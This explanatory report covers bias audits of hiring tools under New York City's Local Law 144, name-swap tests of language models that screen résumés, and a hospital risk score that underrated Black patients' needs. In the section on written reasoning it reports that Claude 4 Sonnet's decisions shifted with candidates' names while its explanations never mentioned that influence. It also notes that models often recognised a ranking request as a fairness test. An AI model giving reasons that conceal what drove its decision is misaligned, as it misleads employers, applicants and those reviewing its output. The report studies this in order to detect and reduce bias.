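The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. According to DCWP's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the auditor must at least calculate selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. The law therefore requires more here than the Northeastern team's audit of pymetrics covered, since that audit left out combined groups such as Black women. If a tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of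 a group scoring above the median for the whole sample.

Candidates may ask for an alternative to the tool, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one protecting disabled applicants, requires an alternative.

An employer that breaks the law owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation and could add to that total.

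### What the law leaves out

The law does not require companies to prove that their hiring software is free of sexism or racism, though some news reports said it did when the law took effect, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues recount in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). An employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, because the law, in DCWP's words, "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

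The law requires auditors to test for bias only by race and sex. It doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy, although discrimination on these grounds has long been a concern in hiring. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces the omission partly to industry lobbying. The law also excludes tools that find candidates before they apply, for instance by searching a bank of CVs.

The most consequential gap is that employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them. Under DCWP's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. Outsiders can't see how an employer uses the output internally. Wright and colleagues note that two employers could use the same model and only one need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight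 to something else.

Vendors have no duties under the law, though a vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The city does not approve auditors. An auditor counts as independent if they don't work for the employer or vendor, have no financial interest in either, and had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool. The client chooses and pays the auditor. These are therefore commissioned external audits, but the employer must publish the main figures even if they are unfavorable.

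### Few employers published an audit

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. Only 11 of the 391 employers had posted both.

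Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so professional jobs were over-represented. The researchers also drew on a list that included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search, which would tend to raise the 5% figure. But when they emailed employers to check the students' results, two of the 26 that replied supplied an audit the students had missed.

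An employer with no published audit may still have been complying with the law, so the data can't show that 95% of these employers were breaking it. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer should have published one. The employer might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law does not cover the one it uses. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report where it is hard to find. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One posted an audit report with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

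In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said that employers had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the employer might have stopped using the tool in New York.

The law gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low published impact ratio as evidence against an employer, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a city fine. Wright and colleagues argue that a lawsuit can cost far more than the fine. Their example supports this only weakly, because iTutorGroup settled an age discrimination case for $365,000, less than the theoretical maximum fine for one year. But employers have had little reason to expect any fine. Gerchick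 and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under the law.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer than the students had, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months on the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 separate audits, since a report often covers several tools or jobs. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had published one, while more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry survey. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between these figures is not a measure of law-breaking.

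Not all employers kept up the yearly schedule. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors posted the new report at the old web address, replacing the previous year's figures.

### Pooled, invented and repeated data

Audits under the law are meant to use records of how real applicants fared. Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected did so. Another 16% used "test data", meaning any other data, and the researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used.

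DCWP allows test data when there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it has not defined that phrase or set any standard for the test data. In one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results had nothing to do with the hiring tool. In another, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. The guidance also permits test data when an employer has not collected information on race and sex, so an employer that never asks applicants about these traits can avoid having its real decisions audited.

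An audit based on real records may pool data from every employer that uses a tool, without separating the types of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time, so a first-time user's audit may include none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's data its audit included, and 62% of audits did not identify the job. The pymetrics data showed that a tool can have a good pooled ratio and still produce adverse impact in particular jobs.

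Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the assessment vendor HireVue contained many identical figures. Gerchick and colleagues call such cases "silent duplicates" because the reports did not mention the repetition. One auditor, DCI Consulting Group, produced all of them. A plausible explanation is that the audits pooled data from several employers, which is lawful, but the researchers could not confirm this. If so, a JetBlue applicant could not tell from the company's report how many of the people in it had applied to JetBlue.

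The scoring rate is another weakness because it measures only who scores in the top half, while employers set their own cut-offs, often much higher. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 scorers, of whom 130 are men and 70 are women, the ratio at that cut-off is 70 / 130, or 0.54. pymetrics had at least tested its models at two different cut-offs.

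### How to read the published ratios

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The other 59% showed no clear pattern.

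The 53% is a share of audits, whereas the earlier study by Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios and found nine below 0.8 among 386. The two findings are therefore closer than they seem. An audit that reports every category has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each had a 2.3% chance (nine in 386) of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio. This is only a rough check because low ratios probably cluster in practice.

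The 53% is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. Some low ratios will be due to chance, since many of these groups are small and the law does not require a significance test. But employers with bad results have an incentive not to publish them, which biases the figure downward.

Auditors may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 50,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of 999. In practice, the exclusion mostly affects applicants classed as Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, or as American Indian or Alaska Native.

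Auditors did not agree on how to calculate impact ratios. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of audits had at least one that did, usually because the auditor had not used the most selected group for comparison.

Some companies nevertheless treated their audits as proof that their tools were unbiased. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", yet the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by that firm in which a tool had failed.

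### What missing data does to an impact ratio

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Several audits lacked this information for more than half of applicants. The auditor must state how many people this affects but leaves them out of the ratios. DCWP does not let auditors guess an applicant's race from other information, such as a name, which avoids one source of error but leaves the data missing.

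Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could move each ratio. Suppose an audit has records for *n* applicants known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and a further *x* applicants are of unknown group. The group's selection rate would be lowest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool had rejected them all. It would be highest if all *x* belonged to it and the tool had selected them all. The true rate therefore satisfies

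s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the comparison group gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, another 50 applicants' group is unknown, and the comparison group's selection rate is 0.5. The published impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.5 = 0.8, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to the group and none was selected, the group's selection rate is 40 / 150, or 0.27. If all 50 were selected, it is 90 / 150, or 0.60. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53, a severe disadvantage for the group, to 1.2, which would mean the tool favours it.

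These limits depend on what one assumes about the 50 people:

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest impact ratio | Highest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None belongs to the group | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Ten belong to the group | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| All 50 belong to the group | 0.53 | 1.20 |
| Any number belong to the group, but the tool is known to have selected 20 of the 50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

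The second row would apply if the group made up a fifth of the known applicants and the auditor assumed the same share among the unknown ones. The last row does not require that assumption. The ratio is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belonged to the group and none of the 20 selected ones did, and highest if the reverse is true. An employer already knows how many of these people its tool selected, so an auditor could narrow the range with almost no extra work. Local Law 144 does not require auditors to report this number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws do so.

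The calculation holds the comparison group's rate fixed, although some of the missing people might belong to that group. If that group also had 100 known applicants, letting both rates vary would widen the third row's range slightly, to 0.52–1.30.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. This assumes that every missing applicant belonged to the group being examined, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. They doubted this assumption too, because research they reviewed suggested that people who withhold their race or sex differ from those who state it.

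Both percentages are based on lower limits, so even the 28% is calculated as if the tool rejected every missing applicant from the group. Both also include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. They therefore don't estimate how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. They do show that a published ratio above 0.8 is weak evidence when many applicants are missing, so the number of unknown applicants is as important to a regulator as the ratio.

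### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head at the time told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. Mayuga said the agency had not received many complaints and described its approach as "education-first".

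The small number of complaints offers little reassurance, because null compliance makes it unlikely that applicants can tell when an employer has broken the law, and those who can may not know how to report it. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). To test the complaint process, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, with questions about hiring tools. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. It told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko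 and Schmidt write for DCI, the auditor whose reports contained the silent duplicates, so their firm has a stake in the law.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of the published audits of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, none yet proved. These concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook in the review or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help. The companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits, so all 32 had at least tried to comply. The comparison does not cover employers that published no audit.

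DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. These refusals matter more than the promises. If an employer has quietly decided that the law does not apply to it, a better complaints system will not catch it, because its applicants cannot see anything to complain about.

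The agency may have become more willing to act in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In November the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement, backed by more money and staff (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). That forecast is about DCWP's work in general, which also includes consumer protection.

The audit requirement appears unchanged. In August 2026, DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the 2023 rule and guidance and announced no amendment. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but places no new duties on private employers.

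### The case for the law

Defenders of the law can point out that almost none of this evidence would exist without it. The 116 audits have many faults, but before July 2023 outsiders who wanted figures on how a commercial hiring tool treated different groups usually had to persuade the vendor to cooperate, as the pymetrics researchers did. Gerchick and colleagues have turned the published results into an open dataset. More than half of those audits contain at least one ratio that an employer would rather not publish, so the law has led to some unfavorable disclosures.

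The law also created paid work for auditors, 11 of whom appear in the data. Wright and colleagues criticize the law but credit it with creating this market and giving auditors a place to experiment with methods. They think its most likely benefit, though less visible, is that employers have to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Whether that helped applicants is unknown, because human recruiters may be more biased than the tool they replaced, and the law does not require anyone to measure their bias.

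Researchers also don't know whether the law has reduced discrimination. They would need to track impact ratios over time for a known set of employers, which is impossible because employers can choose to opt out. Both research teams therefore focus their proposals on making audits public. Wright and colleagues would have the law cover every tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to file a compliant audit with the city before using a tool, and would have the city publish all the audits in one place and keep the old ones.

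Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. On its own, a minimum could lead fewer employers to publish their audits, because a bad result would be more damaging and an employer could still avoid publishing by declaring that the law doesn't cover its tool. The city would need to close that loophole first.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on laws such as Local Law 144. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, it requires employers to disclose their use of hiring tools but does not require bias audits. Courts may consider an employer's own anti-bias testing in discrimination lawsuits, which gives employers some reason to test, but they do not have to publish the results.

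## Name-swap tests of language models that screen job applicants

An auditor with no access to an employer's records can still run a paired test on a hiring tool, using invented applicants who usually differ only in name. Because the auditor chooses the names, the test avoids the missing data that weakens many of New York's published audits. Some vendors now screen CVs with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have run many paired tests on these models. Results differ on which groups the models favour, and random variation in the models' answers can look like bias.

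### From human recruiters to language models

Economists developed the method to study human recruiters. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the design to language models:

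1. They collected about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each job they wrote four candidate profiles and made two copies of each, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. The copies were otherwise identical.
3. They showed a model the job and one profile at a time, told it to act as a hiring manager, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.
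4. They counted the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.

Only those mismatched pairs carry information about the gap. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named copy got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named copy did, and N the number of all pairs. The gap in interview rates is (b − c)/N. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain:

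χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443 among 24,024 pairs. The gap was therefore 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. χ² was about 186, where a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

### Bias that appeared only in realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed that a model can pass a paired test with a simple prompt but fail it with a realistic one. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four that anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). They took real résumés from IT workers, varied the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate.

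Each prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder of discrimination law, and another told the model not to discriminate for or against historically disadvantaged groups. With simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include: the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for the Mistral model grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Mistral accepted about 40% of candidates in the realistic setting, so with an 11-point gap it would accept roughly 45% of Black and 34% of White candidates. The impact ratio for White candidates would be about 0.76,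 which fails the four-fifths rule.

The gap in the commercial models disappeared when the researchers asked for brief written reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps reached 12 points overall, and 15 with some individual instructions. Whenever the realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted passages praising diversity from the text they used from Meta's careers page, which suggests that those passages don't explain the direction.

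Karvonen and Marks did not establish why the extra details mattered, but acceptance rates may be part of the reason. With simple prompts, the four downloadable models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates, and candidates who would be accepted under any name cannot reveal a gap. In the realistic setting, Mistral's acceptance rate fell by more than half, so there were many more borderline candidates for whom a name could change the decision. But the larger Gemma-3 model also became biased while still accepting 83%, so selectivity is not the whole explanation. Auditors should test a tool at roughly the acceptance rate the employer uses.

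### Written reasoning did not disclose the bias

Employers may not be able to catch bias by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched models' explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which can produce longer reasoning, in a setting where it accepted Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned their influence.

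One of those résumés described about 20 years of mostly military IT work. When the candidate was "Tamika Williams", the model wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was "Todd Baker", it gave the military background as a reason to reject him. Either explanation would look sensible to a recruiter who saw only one of them. A single pair like this could be due to chance, so the evidence of bias is the gap across all the résumés.

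### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside the models. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at a series of layers. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people, taken from a separate set of invented scenarios, and used the difference between the averages to define a "race direction", u. While the model screened a résumé, they measured how far each activation v extended in that direction and moved it to the midpoint b between the two groups:

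v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the length of v along u. After the change, all activations have the same value in that direction, whichever race the name suggests. The researchers did the same for gender.

This worked much better than the instructions alone. In the four downloadable models, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The models' scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

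The editing also raised the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67%, an effect that an employer would need to check. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a 12-point gap by raising one group to the other's level would lift the average by only six points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. Editing also requires access to the model's internal states, which customers of commercial models generally lack.

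The study covered only one occupation, compared only Black with White and male with female candidates, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

### Newer tests disagree about who benefits

Later tests do not all show the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models, and only GPT-3.5 favoured White names. Nine of the others favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. The researchers describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023, so there is little evidence about the earlier generation.

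*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a few small differences in hiring did remain significant after correction, and White men's names scored lowest in each case.

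By contrast, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage for men. The researchers asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions.

| Test | Models | What the model had to do | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks | Seven main models from 2024–2025 | Accept or reject for interview | Black and female candidates, by up to 12 points, in realistic prompts |
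| Gao and colleagues | 14 from 2023–2026 | Accept or reject for a phone interview | White and male names with GPT-3.5; Black and female names, or neither, with later models |
| Morla and colleagues | Four | Accept or reject, and give a score | Names other than White men's, slightly, in some hiring tests |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five recent models | Rate, accept or reject, and rank | No group, after correction |
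| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 | Estimate a salary | Male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8% |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers changed. GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.9 points in the interview test by Gao and colleagues, but it estimated higher salaries for men in the test by Keita and colleagues. The male and female résumés in the salary test also differed in wording, so a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. For GPT-4o-mini, only the wording made a significant difference.

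That does not explain all of the results. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimates of three other models by 1.2% to 1.5% when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter. When the prompt described a senior expert with fairness training, the effect was significant for only one of them. The results may also depend on what the model is asked, since a model could be more likely to pick women for interviews and still estimate lower pay for them.

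The job may also affect the result. Gao and colleagues report a single gap for each model, pooled across all their job advertisements, and the pymetrics data showed that pooling can hide disparities in particular jobs. Anyone using these tests to judge a hiring tool therefore needs a test that matches the tool's model, prompt and job.

The format of a test can affect its results. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications at once. When the applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equal. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties do not prove that the models were concealing a preference. The researchers had to mix candidates of different quality to get informative rankings. In those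 rankings, appearing first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places, at least as much as any estimated effect of race. An auditor who always listed White candidates first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

### Identical CVs, different scores

A model may also score the same application differently each time. For *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026), the campaign group Privacy International tested free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, then sent the same CV to all ten listings for a role.

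Talenteria gave the identical legal applications scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. In a second round, the testers set the platform to reject applications that scored below 6. Two of the identical applications did, but the platform left both unsorted, apparently because of a fault. Manatal scored the CVs that staff had written more consistently, giving eight of the ten technologist applications the same score. But it gave a technologist CV written by ChatGPT 55% on one submission and 78% on another.

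Both platforms also gave the ChatGPT versions higher scores than the staff's own CVs, even though those versions had unfilled placeholders instead of a degree. Talenteria (2026) replied that a CV tailored to the wording of an advertisement may contain more matching terms. The company acknowledged some variability, pointed out that human reviewers vary too, and said it had since changed its models and scoring. Manatal did not respond.

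These results show how easily an auditor could mistake other variation in scores for bias. Privacy International's testers got scores of 7.2 and 5.5 from Talenteria for the same person's legal CV. If an auditor had sent that CV once under a man's name and once under a woman's, and received those two scores, the gap would have looked like serious discrimination. The tests do not show bias against a group, because Privacy International did not vary any signal of race or sex.

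### Measuring the noise first

The remedy is to submit each name more than once and compare the differences between names with the differences between repeats. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) did this with nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. It counted a change in a summary's tone as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between repeats of the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name produced a large change, repeating the old name had also produced one. Most of the large changes therefore involved résumés that the models described inconsistently even when the name stayed the same.

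Comparing several groups at once makes noise harder to judge. Morla and colleagues tested six names on each profile and, in an early draft, compared the spread between the highest and lowest scores with the difference between two repeats of the same request. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. They later proved that with normally distributed noise, the spread among six scores averages about 2.25 times the difference between two, even if the names have no effect. An auditor should compare the spread across six names with the spread across six repeats of one name.

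A small test can also show a gap that is due to chance. GPT-5.4-mini gave the two copies different answers in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues tested, or 7.4%, favouring the White name in 871 and the Black name in 904. At the same rate, a test of 100 pairs would produce about seven mismatches. If each were equally likely to favour either name, the seven would split five to two or more unevenly 45% of the time, giving a gap of at least three percentage points.

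Inconsistent scores can harm applicants even when no group loses overall. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score candidates using only the sentence in each summary that assessed their suitability for the job. No group consistently scored higher. But for 14% of the résumés, the scores under eight different names varied by at least two points out of ten, compared with 5% when it scored the résumés themselves. Some of that variation would appear even if the same name were used all eight times. An audit that compared only group averages would miss the variation, which could decide who gets an interview.

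### Do names signal race or class?

Names carry information about class as well as race, so a model that rates "Tamika" and "Todd" differently might be responding to either. Morla and colleagues asked models what their test names suggested. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social class they inferred also differed along racial lines. The researchers therefore attribute any disparity to everything a name conveys.

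One way to answer this objection is to signal race without names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges in the same two cities with broadly similar academic standing. The downloadable models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and editing the race direction reduced the gap. These results make class a less likely explanation but do not rule it out, because colleges also differ in prestige and the race direction may contain information about class.

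The recent results also count against a simple class penalty. If models penalized names that suggested a poorer background, Black-associated names should have done worse, but in most of these tests they did better or no differently. The distinction between class and race matters less for a claim of disparate impact, because a class penalty can still fall mainly on one racial group.

### What a paired test cannot show

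A paired test can detect only the effects of the signals it varies. Research reviewed in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found that models make racially biased decisions from dialect alone, and that the prose of a résumé can reveal a candidate's identity even without the name. Auditors can vary more signals, as Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) did in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, which tested age, place of residence, language and signs of disability as well as sex. But Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, notes that the test will still miss any proxy the auditor has not thought of.

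A paired test also cannot show how a tool affects real applicants, because it holds qualifications fixed. Suppose a model marks down anyone with a two-year career break. It would give the same score to a man and a woman with identical breaks, and so pass the test. If a larger share of the women applying had taken such breaks, it would still reject women more often. Finding that disparity requires records of real applicants, like those in the 2026 pymetrics study.

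The effect on applicants also depends on whether recruiters follow the model's advice. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI advice. They followed the advice up to 90% of the time even when it was moderately biased.

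## A hospital risk score that underestimated how sick Black patients were

In 2019 four researchers showed that a commercial risk score, which US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, rated Black patients as needing less care than equally sick White patients. They found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' medical records. A paired test like those used on hiring tools would have missed it, because the software did not take race as an input and changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

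### How the score chose patients

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used products, without naming it or its vendor. By industry estimates, tools like it score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

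The software uses a patient's age, sex and insurance claims for the past year, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit from the programme.

The score's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but the vendor used cost as a proxy, training the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this was reasonable. The programme existed partly to save money, sicker people generally cost more, and insurers record costs reliably. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged their accuracy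 by how well they predicted cost.

### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers had the hospital's records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. For each patient and year, the records showed the risk score, the patient's later medical costs, and the patient's later health, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

Their test for bias is a form of calibration. If R is the score and Y is the outcome of interest, a score is free of this kind of bias when

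E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome, Y. Whether they do depends on which outcome the auditor chooses.

The score failed when Y was health. At the 97th percentile of risk, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. A count of diagnoses may miss illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor, but laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using results from earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated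 that gaps of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

With cost as Y, the score looked fair:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Annual cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Annual cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Both results can be true because Black patients received less care for the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

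The study does not establish why spending differed. Everyone in it had insurance, but people with little money can still find it hard to travel to a clinic or take time off work. Mistrust and discrimination may also contribute. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. Those with a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

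### Why routine tests would have passed the score

A score that predicts cost perfectly can still be unfair. In an invented example, a White patient with three chronic conditions sees specialists regularly, while a Black patient with five struggles to get time off for appointments.

| | Chronic conditions | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patient | 3 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Black patient | 5 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

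An auditor checking accuracy and calibration on cost would find no problem, because both predictions are correct and a score of $8,000 corresponds to $8,000 in costs for both patients. Yet the Black patient had to be much sicker to get the same score. A Black patient with only three conditions and the same difficulty getting care would probably cost less than $8,000, and would miss a cut-off that the White patient meets. Better modelling would not help, because the predictions are already perfect. The unfairness appears only in the column for chronic conditions, which an auditor doesn't need when checking predictions of cost.

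*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the real model too. This is true if the check compares the score with cost or use of care. But comparing the score with blood tests is also fairly conventional, and it exposed the problem as soon as someone with the right records tried it.

The four-fifths rule would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients. That gives White patients an impact ratio of 0.63, and an auditor who applied this employment-law rule would have reported a bias against them. But selection rates don't account for need, and the Black patients in this sample had 1.90 chronic conditions on average, compared with 1.20 for the White patients.

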